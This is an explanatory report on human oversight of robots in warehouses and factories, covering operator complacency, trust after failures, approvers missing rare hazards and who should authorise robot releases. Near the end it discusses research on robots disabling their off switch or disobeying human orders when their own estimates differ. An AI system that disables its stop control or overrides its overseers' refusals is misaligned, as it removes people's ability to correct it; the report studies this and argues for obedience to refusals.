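The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking down until about a second before the car hit. The investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

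The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it seldom reviewed recordings from the cameras facing its operators. The car's original emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, so the operator was the main protection against a mistake.

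According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the operator had to watch the road while also monitoring diagnostic messages on a display in the centre of the car and tagging events for later review. The 1993 experiment gives reason to expect that someone with extra tasks will monitor less well, but the NTSB blamed distraction by her phone, which was not part of her job. Relieving an attendant of all other duties removes one cause of complacency, but the attendant may still turn to other distractions on a long, uneventful shift.

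The crash shows that an employer can create conditions in which operators stop watching, and that recordings of this are useless if nobody reviews them, but one crash can't show how often it happens. A plant with an attended stage could review recordings of a few randomly chosen minutes from each shift and count how often the attendant looks at the robot.

### What happens to trust after a visible failure?

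People's trust in a robot depends on what it does. In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) had 39 people work with a robot in a virtual-reality warehouse. Each participant pulled a lever to make the robot fetch a package from a high shelf. The robot succeeded in two tasks and failed in four. Its gripper did not work in two of the failures, and it knocked over a shelf in the other two. After each failure, the participant had to climb a staircase to get the package.

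Trust averaged 4.04 on a six-point scale after the successful tasks and 2.71 after the failures, a large difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. Participants rated their trust at 3.91 before they used the robot, based on a picture of it, and at 2.96 at the end. After one failure of each type, participants saw an on-screen explanation of what had happened and what to do next, which restored a little of the lost trust.

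| Failure | Trust without an explanation | Trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper does not work | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| The robot knocks over a shelf | 2.35 | 2.76 |

These figures seem to contradict the results for the KUKA arm, where people without feedback kept trusting the robot after it failed. The most likely reason is that the two failures had different consequences for the participant. The simulated robot never delivered the package, so the participant had to climb the stairs. The KUKA arm jerked about for 10 seconds, then obeyed, and the participant finished the job. Near misses in a factory are more like the KUKA failure. When a robot stops a little too late but touches nobody, the worker suffers no consequences and may learn nothing from it.

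The virtual-reality experiment does not show that people correct their reliance well, either. The robot failed in four of six tasks, so a sharp fall in trust was the only sensible response. Glawe and colleagues also measured trust only by questionnaire, and participants could not vary how closely they monitored the robot.

In *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026) had 80 engineering students take turns with a real robot arm to build a block tower or work with it to guide a ball along a path. The researchers made the arm stop unexpectedly, give confusing status messages or move in the wrong way. All three kinds of error affected the students' heart rhythms, and errors lowered their trust ratings. Unexpected stops mainly reduced how reliable the arm seemed, while wrong movements most reduced how safe the students felt. The researchers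 call these results preliminary and do not report the size of the drops.

The reaction to unexpected stops is a reason to be wary of using trust ratings to judge a robot's safety. A protective stop often looks like a fault to the person standing next to the robot. If workers rate a robot lower whenever it stops, its maker could earn better ratings by making it stop less often, including in situations where it should stop.

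Biton and colleagues also found that clear signals helped trust recover after an error. They treat this as a benefit, but it is one only if the robot deserves the trust. Lights and messages lowered trust in the KUKA arm by revealing its faults, and explanations raised trust in the virtual robot after faults that everyone had seen. To judge either effect, we need to know whether people afterwards watched the robot about as closely as they should, and only Legler and Bullinger measured anything close to that.

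### When people rely on a robot too little

Trusting a robot too little also causes problems. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration* notes that undervaluing a robot can overload the operator, who takes on work the robot could have done. People may also hesitate, move more slowly or keep farther away than they need to, so the plant loses the productivity it removed the fence to gain.

False alarms are a common reason people disable safeguards. If a supervisor's first 20 alerts about a robot turn out to be a trolley, a shadow and a loose sheet of plastic wrap, she may switch off the sound. The protection is then weaker than if the system had raised fewer alarms. Workers react similarly when they bypass a safeguard because it keeps stopping the machine.

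Relying on a robot too little can also be dangerous. Needless stops lead to extra restarts, which have their own dangers, and a worker who does not trust a gripper may reach in to straighten the part. Employers should want workers to rely on a robot as much as its actual performance justifies, but they often do not know how well a new humanoid performs.

Some people may underuse a robot regardless of how it performs. In the KUKA experiment, participants differed widely in whether they would want to work with the robot again, and neither failures nor feedback changed their answers much. Legler and Bullinger suspect that some disliked having new technology at work.

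### From students to shift workers

Nearly all this evidence about robots comes from people who do not work with them for a living. All of Cymek's and Biton's participants were students, and only three of the 39 people in the virtual-reality experiment worked in production. Sessions were also short, about an hour with the KUKA arm, whereas a factory worker may spend years beside the same machine.

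Factory workers have reasons to be more careful than students. They can be badly hurt, they know colleagues who have been, and some have learned to recognise the sounds a machine makes before it fails. An artificial failure in a laboratory doesn't pose the same threat. But Legler and Bullinger point out that workers also believe their workplace is safe because somebody inspected it before the work began.

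Laboratory sessions may understate complacency in a factory, where robots rarely fail, even if they overstate how casually people treat danger. The KUKA arm failed in one of every five cycles on average, and the virtual robot in two of every three tasks. If people disregard nearly half the failures of a machine that fails this often, they are unlikely to be more alert around one that has run perfectly for months.

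Studies of real workers are scarcer and only partly match the laboratory results. *Understanding Is Key* examined expert railway signallers working with an automated system under normal conditions. In laboratories, trust depends heavily on how reliable and competent a system seems. Among the signallers, understanding of the automation best distinguished those who intervened often from those who seldom did. Signallers who understood the system better and had more faith in it were more content to leave it unmonitored.

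This could be good judgement, since people who understand a system may know when it is safe to look away. It could also be the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey described in experts. To tell which, researchers would have to know how the signallers reacted to failures, which are rare in normal work. A supervisor would also find it harder to understand a learned controller that well, because it has no written rules to study.

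A study of older workers who assembled parts with a robot also supports the concern about divided attention. Although the workers liked the technology, they took longer and made more errors when they had a second task. *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* (Billing, Fraboni and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study.

None of these experiments followed trained workers beside a robot for months, and Biton and his colleagues list long-term trust and real industrial use as future work. A plant could collect some of this evidence itself. Legler and Bullinger propose staging harmless failures to keep workers alert, with clear signals so that nobody misses them. The signals seem essential, because participants without them disregarded the later failures almost as often as the earlier ones. Without signals, staged failures might even teach workers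 that failures are harmless.

Suppose a plant staged one such failure a week for each of 20 workers over six months and recorded whether they reacted correctly. The first four weeks and the last four would each provide 80 observations. If the share of correct reactions fell from 90% to 70% between those periods, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance, although repeated tests of the same 20 people are less informative than tests of 80 different people. Weekly failures would also be far more frequent than real ones should be, and that frequency would help keep workers alert. Even a steady 90% would therefore be an optimistic estimate of how many workers would react correctly to a real failure after a year without any.

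## Do human approvers catch the releases that should be refused?

A supervisor who approves releases has one advantage over an attendant who watches for failures, because the robot stays in its cage until she decides. She can still mistakenly refuse a robot that is ready, or approve one that is not. An unready robot is one she would have kept in its cage if she had known all the facts, for example that somebody was kneeling in the aisle or that a technician had fitted the wrong gripper.

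### A robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues tested how passers-by responded when a small wheeled robot asked them to open the locked doors of two Harvard student residences. Signs told residents not to let anyone follow them in, and an email less than a week earlier had warned students about thieves who got in that way. A hidden operator steered the robot and chose its phrases. The robot could get in only if somebody held the door or pressed the button for wheelchair users.

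| Request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot with cookies asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

In the third condition, the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, a fictional delivery firm. People on their own were four times as likely to let this robot in as the plain one, although the logo was no evidence that it had permission to enter. Many who met the plain robot said they could not tell what it was for, while nearly everyone who met the robot with the logo thought it was delivering cookies.

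The other comparisons are less certain. People who were alone let the plain robot in 19% of the time and out 40% of the time. Booth and colleagues conclude that they were equally likely to do either, because the difference was not statistically significant, but a test with 26 people could easily have missed a real difference.

In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. But many people may have voiced the fear only when interviewed afterwards. The interviewer asked those who had helped what concerns they had, and asked those who had refused why they refused. Asking about concerns prompts people to list worries, which could partly explain why most of those who mentioned a bomb had helped.

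One group asked the robot whether it had an access card, then let it in after it repeated its request. According to Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust*, only one person considered whether the robot was authorised to enter.

A warehouse supervisor faces a similar decision when a robot with a plausible errand requests entry to an aisle. If her screen describes the trip as a "routine tote run", the label may reassure her as the cookies reassured the students, even though it doesn't show who is in the aisle. But checking robots is part of her job, and she may have to answer for a mistake. The students had no such duty, and some treated the robot as a joke. One let it in so that she could post the video on Snapchat. The students also met only one strange request, whereas the supervisor may handle hundreds of ordinary ones a week. The admission rates are therefore a poor guide to what would happen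 in a factory, though the effect of the robot's appearance is more likely to carry over.

### Pilots who had to consent

Airline pilots are trained to check what automation proposes, but they still approve some actions they should refuse. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation could act on an instruction only with the pilot's consent, which is level 5 on the automation scale described earlier. Every descent contained a problem that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in, but the pilots often failed to notice it, especially when short of time.

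The type of problem mattered too. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), by the same researchers, distinguishes goal conflicts, where the instruction itself is wrong (such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft), from implementation conflicts, where the automation would carry out a valid instruction in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

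In an example from Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2000), a pilot enters a new landing runway, and the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means approaching from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to respect those limits. The pilot confirms that the runway has changed and has no reason to look for a deletion.

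A warehouse supervisor could make the same mistake. She approves a trip to aisle 4 and checks that aisle 4 is clear, but the planned route also cuts through the packing area because a pallet is blocking the usual way. An approval request should therefore list everything the robot will do and highlight whatever differs from its last trip.

Approvers may miss a problem even when the information they need is displayed. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Likewise, a supervisor could open the camera view and miss the person in it, and a log of whether she opened the view would not reveal the mistake.

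In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson found that pilots detected fewer problems when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense because people check less when they trust whoever sent the instruction. The second is odd because distrust should make people check more. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well and could not predict what it would do. If so, teaching supervisors how the robots behave will help more than telling them to be suspicious.

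### Why people miss rare problems

The pilots missed problems even though every descent contained one. A supervisor, by contrast, may go all day without a request that should be refused, which makes the next one harder to catch. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people who search images become disturbingly inaccurate when the target seldom appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. It adds that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also affected.

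How often each kind of problem occurs matters, as well as how often problems occur overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by game players looking for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If 2% of a warehouse's release requests should be refused, most of that 2% may involve a parked trolley. The supervisor could become good at spotting trolleys and still miss an electrician lying on the floor behind a rack, if that happens only once a year.

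People miss rare targets partly because they lean towards the answer that is usually right, and partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute the missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

Feedback can make the bias stronger. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became biased against reporting rare targets only when told after each answer whether it was right. A supervisor gets a misleading version of this feedback. Nearly every robot she approves completes its trip without trouble. Most of the unready ones do too, because the person in the aisle moves or the scanners stop the robot,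 so approving them looks correct.

An aisle is easier to search than an X-ray of a packed suitcase, so these miss rates probably overstate how often a supervisor with a clear camera view would overlook someone. But she also has to notice things she isn't looking for. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. One of the scans included a picture of a gorilla, and only 4 of the radiologists reported it.

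### What is an approval step worth?

An approval step prevents some bad releases and delays some good robots. Compared with releasing every robot that asks, its average value per request is:

qhL − (1 − q)fB

- q is the share of requests that are unready.
- h is the share of unready requests that the approver refuses.
- L is the average loss from a bad release.
- f is the share of ready robots that she wrongly refuses.
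- B is the cost of a needless refusal.

The first term is the loss the approver avoids by refusing unready robots, and the second is the loss she causes by holding back ready ones. Robots she approves drop out of the formula because they would have left their cages anyway. The formula assumes that somebody fixes the problem before a refused robot comes up for release again.

Suppose, for illustration, that a warehouse handles 1,000 requests to release robots from their cages, and 2% are for robots that aren't ready. With no approval step, it would release 20 unready robots.

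| | Careful approver | Hasty approver |
|---|---|---|
| Unready robots refused (h) | 90% | 50% |
| Ready robots refused (f) | 5% | 1% |
| Bad releases | 2 | 10 |
| Needless refusals | 49 | About 10 |
| Value of the step | 18L − 49B | 10L − 9.8B |

The careful approver is the better choice if a bad release does at least 4.9 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That seems likely when people are in the aisle, but a manager reading a weekly report may prefer the hasty approver. The report shows the 49 needless refusals as lost time, while the hasty approver's eight additional bad releases probably go unrecorded unless one hurts somebody.

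L, the average cost of a bad release, depends on how well the automatic protections work. Suppose a needless refusal costs $5 and a bad release averages only $200 because the scanners nearly always stop the robot in time. The careful approver then saves $3,355 per 1,000 requests, before her wages. If only 0.1% of requests were unready, she would lose the warehouse about $70 per 1,000, and the break-even point is about one unready request in 720. An employer may want to keep the approval step even when unready requests are rarer than that, since a dollar figure is a crude measure of a crushed hand. Still, approval saves the most when robots are often unready, and the rare-target experiments suggest that h would also fall as unready robots became rarer.

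The hasty approver could catch more unready robots just by becoming more suspicious. Under the usual statistical model of such decisions, if she refused 5% of ready robots instead of 1%, with no better information, she would refuse about 75% of the unready ones instead of 50%. To reach 90% without refusing more ready robots, she would have to get better at telling the two apart. That would require a better view, more time or more knowledge. Some remedies for weak approval improve this ability, but others only make people more suspicious.

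### Does a second approver help?

A hasty approver misses half the unready robots. If a second hasty approver works independently and either can refuse a release, together they miss a quarter. This cuts bad releases from 10 to 5 but raises needless refusals from about 10 to about 20.

Now suppose both approvers look at the same display, and 8 of the 20 problems do not appear on it. The first approver refuses 10 of the 12 unready robots whose problems are visible, which is still 50% of the total. The second refuses the same proportion of the remaining two, or 1.7 on average. Bad releases fall only from 10 to 8.3, because neither approver can see the 8 problems missing from the display.

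The approvers may also rely on each other. If each refuses only 60% of the robots with visible problems because a colleague is checking too, the pair refuses about 10 unready robots, no more than one approver would refuse working alone.

Experiments on double checking give mixed results. Chen and Howe cite one in which two people searched the same images and together missed as many targets as the better of the two would have missed alone. If one person overlooked a target, the other usually did as well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later study that found a benefit from a second searcher.

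The groups at the dormitory door are a warning that people may be less cautious together than alone. If two people each had an independent 19% chance of helping the plain robot, at least one would have helped it about 34% of the time. Groups, most of which were pairs, let it in 71% of the time. Booth and colleagues suggest that people suppressed private doubts or assumed somebody else would deal with the problem. Groups may also have found the robot more fun than individuals did, and 14 groups are too few for a firm conclusion.

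A second approver is more useful if she has different information from the first. One could stand at the end of the aisle while the other checks the robot's load, software version and route. Each should decide before learning the other's answer, and the robot should need approval from both. A second approver costs another wage and adds waiting time, so the arrangement makes more sense for a commissioning release or the first trip with a new tool than for 120 routine trips an hour.

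### Fewer requests, at better times

A supervisor who handles fewer requests has more time for each. If software releases the safest robots without asking her, unready robots also make up a larger share of the requests she sees. Suppose it releases 500 of the 1,000 robots, and two of those are unready. She then sees 18 unready robots among 500 requests, or 3.6% instead of 2%. The hasty approver would have to refuse at least 56% of them, up from 50%, to keep the warehouse's total number of bad releases from rising. That seems achievable with half the workload, but only if the filter is as good as assumed. If the filter released six unready robots instead of two, she would need to refuse 71% of the remaining unready ones. The conformal method for deciding when a robot should ask for help could serve as such a filter, within the limits already described.

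Better timing should also help, because the pilots did worse under time pressure. The robot could send its request while it is still loading, so it loses no time while the approver checks. But if she approves a trip two minutes before the robot leaves, somebody may walk into the aisle after she has looked, so the approval has to expire quickly.

Forcing the supervisor to wait before she can press the button is a weaker remedy. Becker and colleagues list a compulsory delay among the measures that failed to eliminate misses of rare targets. They also describe experiments in which people did not search an image more thoroughly even when an eye tracker showed them which parts they had not yet looked at. A delay helps a supervisor who wants to check but lacks the time, but does little if she has already made up her mind.

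### Reasons shown with the request

A request could include the software's reasons for rating the robot as ready, but such explanations may restore trust whether or not it is warranted, as they did with the virtual warehouse robot. If the software has missed a picker, a message such as "aisle clear, confidence 98%" reveals the mistake no better than a green symbol would.

She would probably gain more from a short list of specific things to look for. In one experiment reported in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and also for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the particular objects. An on-screen question such as "Is anyone kneeling or lying down?" may therefore work better than "Is the aisle safe?" The experiment did not test such questions, though, and part of the gap came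 from rarity, since the gap disappeared when category targets were four times as common as particular objects.

Accurate warnings help too, as the fault lights on the KUKA arm showed. But all this adds reading time and clutter. Five questions at two seconds each would add almost three hours to 1,000 requests, and a supervisor who answers "no" to the same five questions all day may stop reading them. A list also draws attention away from whatever is not on it, so the plant has to update it after near misses.

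### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The supervisor could also decide before the software displays its assessment. The circuit-board experiment supports this indirectly, since people who inspected boards after a robot found fewer of the defects it had missed. If the supervisor and the software disagree, she and the engineers will know that something needs a closer look.

One version would require her to mark the most worrying spot in the camera view before she can approve. Becker and colleagues describe a similar change to the usual search task, in which researchers asked people which item looked most like the target instead of whether a target was present. The extra misses for rare targets disappeared, but they came back when other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item really was a target. A supervisor might likewise mark a shape behind a rack, decide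 that it is probably a coat, and approve the trip.

The warehouse can still use the mark by having the robot slow down near the marked spot, or stop short of it until its scanners have a clear view. Most of these delays would be unnecessary, because 980 of every 1,000 marks would be on something harmless. If each mark took five seconds of the supervisor's time and delayed the robot by ten, that would add up to about 1.4 hours of her time and 2.8 hours of robot time per 1,000 marks.

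### Planted test cases

Of these remedies, planted test cases have the most direct experimental support. Many countries require them in airport security, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. A warehouse could mix real requests with test requests that show recorded camera views of someone crouching in an aisle. The control system must not move a robot when someone approves a test request.

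Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real searches. Adding 50 searches that always contained a T, with feedback after each one, helped students find more Ts in the real searches. Spreading the extra searches out worked about as well as grouping them in one block, where only half contained a T. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students took about 8% longer to decide that there was no T.

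In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted searches. A warehouse that plants only recordings of crouching pickers may therefore make its supervisors better at spotting crouching pickers and little else. It would need recordings of many different postures, clothes and faults, including robots with the wrong tool or a changed route.

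Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared planted cases with double screening at the same total workload. Planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People then found more of the real targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without one. In the first of two experiments, they took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The trade-off may still be worthwhile for robots, since a needless refusal does far less harm than a needless cancer scare.

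Planted cases can also be used to estimate h. If a supervisor refuses 45 of 50 planted requests, her true refusal rate for unready robots is probably between 78% and 97%, provided real problems are as easy to spot as planted ones. The warehouse has no other easy way to measure h, because it never learns about most of the unready robots she approves. But the estimate holds only while the tests continue. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a block of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen searches.

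Planting test cases at the rate Becker and colleagues used would add 200 requests for every 1,000 real ones, or about 33 minutes of work at 10 seconds each. Supervisors may resent the tests if managers use the results to discipline them. A supervisor who suspects an alarming picture is a test might also respond to a real emergency by pressing "refuse" and doing nothing else, so the screen has to show her at once whether it was a test.

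### Rotation and production pressure

The case for rotating approvers is indirect. If people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, a supervisor who approves releases for 30 minutes and then does something else should miss fewer than one who does it all day. Rotation also means more handovers, and the new approver may not know, for example, that a cleaning crew is due in ten minutes. A written note and a minute's overlap would help, but would add two minutes of paid time to each change.

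Managers can undo all these measures by rewarding speed. In the approval formula, the employer bears both L and B. A supervisor whose bonus depends on how many trips the robots complete bears part of B and, unless somebody gets hurt, none of L, so she does best for herself by approving everything. Rewards can also improve detection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still affected their performance more than reward did.

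An employer could leave refusals out of the supervisor's performance figures and have somebody outside production review a sample of both approvals and refusals. The supervisor would probably then refuse more ready robots. If f rose from 1% to 5%, the warehouse would have 39 more needless refusals per 1,000 requests, which would waste about two hours of robot time if each lasted three minutes. Without the review, she might refuse too many robots, since refusals would no longer count against her. Pickers who had to do the waiting robots' work would then soon press her to approve everything again.

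## Should operators hold the authority to release robots?

Operators who approve releases make mistakes, but any person or software that decided instead could also be wrong. An operator may be the best judge of whether an aisle is clear but a poor judge of whether a humanoid's balancing software is ready to be used there. Whether operators should hold the authority may therefore differ between commissioning release, operating release and restart.

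### What operators know that an assessor may miss

A safety engineer who spends two days at a warehouse can measure stopping distances and test the scanners. The people who work there may know things the engineer might not see during the visit: that the floor near the loading dock gets wet when it rains, that pickers duck under the conveyor at the end of a shift, and that temporary staff arrive in December with little training.

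An employer could collect operators' knowledge just by asking, without giving them any authority. But an engineer with a deadline can write down their concerns and carry on without addressing them. If the operators can refuse the release, the engineer has to fix the problem or show them that it doesn't matter.

Operators who work beside the robot bear the risk, unlike a supervisor who releases it from a control room, so they have a claim to a say in its release, however good their judgement is. A picker who doesn't understand the stopping tests may still object to being the person the robot hits if the tests were wrong. This is a better argument for letting her refuse a release than for letting her approve one, because approving it would also expose cleaners and electricians who use the same aisle and may not have been asked.

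More control might also improve operators' jobs. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, cites survey data that associate cobots with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more people working alone. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Designing tasks in human-robot interaction* (2025), 112 people did assembly work with lightweight robots and had a better experience when they had more say over timing, methods and decisions. This supports letting operators choose when to call for a robot, but it doesn't show that they can tell whether the robot is safe. The finding about working alone matters more for release, because a lone operator has no colleague to notice a mistake or to back her up when she refuses to release a robot.

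### When does it pay to ask a person?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot's decision to defer to a person as a simple game. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. It aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. The person knows whether the action would help or harm her.

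If the operator always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse on average than the robot acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether its action would help or harm, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones.

Suppose that releasing a robot is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −40 with probability 0.4:

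- If the robot goes without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10.
- A robot that decides alone therefore does best to stay in its cage, which is worth 0.
- With a faultless approver, only the good releases happen, and the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- If the approver is wrong with probability e, whether the release is good or bad, the average is 0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 40 = 6 − 22e.

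The last figure reaches zero when e is about 0.27, so relying on an approver who is wrong more often than that does more harm than leaving the robot in its cage.

The threshold for the approver's error rate, e, changes as the robot improves. If only 2% of releases were bad, a robot that never asked would average 9. Asking the approver would average 9.8 − 10.6e, which is better only if she is wrong less than about 7.5% of the time. But if a bad release lost 1,000 instead of 40, the robot should again stay in its cage unless somebody approves, and an approver would be useful with an error rate of up to 33%. A good safety record is therefore a weak reason to stop asking people if the rare failures are severe.

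Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about the value of acting follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

- E[π′] is, on average, how much more likely the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises. It is high if she can tell good actions from bad ones.
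- Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess.

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's skill. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The paper's example of when a robot should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

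### Which mistakes does the approver make?

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, they assume that people err mainly when little is at stake. This assumption favours approval. The table shows the first example under this assumption, then with two other approvers who are wrong equally often, about 17% of the time.

| Approver's mistakes | Good releases refused | Bad releases approved | Average value |
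|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly when little is at stake | 27% | 2% | 4.1 |
| Equally likely either way | 17% | 17% | 2.3 |
| Only by approving bad releases | 0% | 42% | −0.7 |

Approvers with the same overall accuracy can be valuable or harmful, depending on which mistakes they make. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error, and describes the original game's assumptions as typically unrealistic. That objection seems right for robots near people. The experiments on rare targets suggest that approvers are likely to overlook unusual problems, such as a person lying on the floor behind a rack, who would be in great danger.

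The game makes other simplifications that matter. The person deciding knows what the robot's action is worth and receives the benefit or harm. In a warehouse, the supervisor has to infer the action's worth from a screen, and a picker gets hurt if the decision is wrong. Switching off is always safe in the game, but a biped may fall when it stops. The game has only one round, so nobody gets tired or learns to trust the robot. It also requires a single number for the harm of a crushed hand.

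Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can learn about its objective only from the person. If it had another source of information, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, investigate and then decide for itself. A robot with scanners has such a source, so its designers should make sure that nothing it learns lets it bypass the stop button.

### Should a robot ever disobey?

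An operator with authority over release can give a bad order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that always obeys with one that uses a person's orders to estimate what she wants, then acts on that estimate. If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is right, the best estimating robot does better on average than the obedient one. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the estimating robot gains from its independence in the long run, but the more slowly it learns from her orders.

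The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with missing features, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features did less damage because they made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

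Suppose a supervisor refuses to release a robot because a cleaning crew is about to hose down the aisle. If the robot's model covers only distances, speeds and loads, her refusal will look like an error, and a robot that corrected human errors would leave its cage. If she approves a release while the scanner detects somebody in the robot's path, the robot has better information than she does and should stay where it is. The robot should obey every refusal but treat an approval as permission that the automatic protections can override, because a wrong release can do far more harm than a wrong refusal. Milli and colleagues do not distinguish between orders to go and orders to stay.

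One proposed way to detect that a robot's model is missing features is to have the robot obey every order during a trial period and check how often its model, fitted to each order separately, would have chosen the action ordered. If the model's choices and the orders often differ, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In simulation, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

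A warehouse could do something similar during the attended stage. The software would record whether it would have released the robot, but would not act on the result. Engineers would investigate every case in which the supervisor refused a release that the software rated safe. Some of her refusals would be mistakes, but others would reveal information that the software had no way to obtain.

### What do workers do with more control?

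Operators may have useful knowledge but fail to use it when they are in a hurry. In *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025) gave 40 Dutch students different amounts of control over a robot arm. Each student assembled five keyboards by hand, then five with the arm, which could fetch keyboards, scan barcodes, collect keys and inspect the result. They had seven and a half minutes per keyboard.

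One group of students could only pause the arm. A second could also change its speed and decide which tasks it did, and a third could do all of this and edit its program. To test for complacency, the researchers made the arm collect some faulty keys. To pass, a student had to leave the faulty keys in their sockets in at least two of three checks.

| What students could change | Students | Keyboards finished faster than by hand | Students who passed the complacency test |
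|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses only | 15 | 16 of 75 | 6 of 15 |
| Pauses, speed and tasks | 13 | 28 of 64 | 4 of 11 |
| Pauses, speed, tasks and program | 12 | 21 of 59 | 8 of 11 |

The third group's result appears to support giving operators more control, since people who study a robot's program may pay more attention to what the robot does. But some of these students had removed the faulty step, so they had fewer errors to catch. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

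Of the 25 students who could change the arm's speed, 21 raised it. Six of the 12 who could edit the program said they left it alone because they felt short of time. Two who edited it without help made the arm less predictable, so it missed keys or halted in unexpected places. The researchers conclude that students used their control mainly to work faster, and put themselves under more strain as a result.

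None of these choices involved releasing a robot into a shared workspace, and the students did not risk hand injuries. But an operator with a deadline has a similar incentive to hurry, and a faster robot needs a larger separation distance. An employer can guard against this by letting operators slow a robot freely but requiring a new assessment before anyone raises its speed limit.

Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 managers and operators at 15 small and medium-sized Dutch manufacturers for their field study, *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces*. Fifteen of the 20 operators said they programmed the robot arm themselves. At such firms, it makes little sense to ask whether an engineer or an operator should decide when to release the robot, because one person does much of both jobs.

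Operators at nine of the 15 firms became less aware of what the arm was doing, mostly because they checked it or its output less often as it kept working well. At the other six, operators kept checking for practical reasons, such as having to finish each part by hand or not trusting an unstable application. All the operators assumed that if the arm did its first few tasks correctly, it would do the rest correctly. That assumption is dangerous when restarting a robot. In the American cell where a worker died in 2018, the robots completed two normal cycles before the fatal one.

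Experience seems to have made some operators more sceptical. Operators at seven firms said they trusted robots only with reservations, usually because of earlier trouble with them, and one had "seen robots do weird things over time". These are self-reports, and Wolffgramm and colleagues did not test whether the sceptics caught more faults. Still, an employer choosing who approves releases might prefer somebody who has seen a robot fail.

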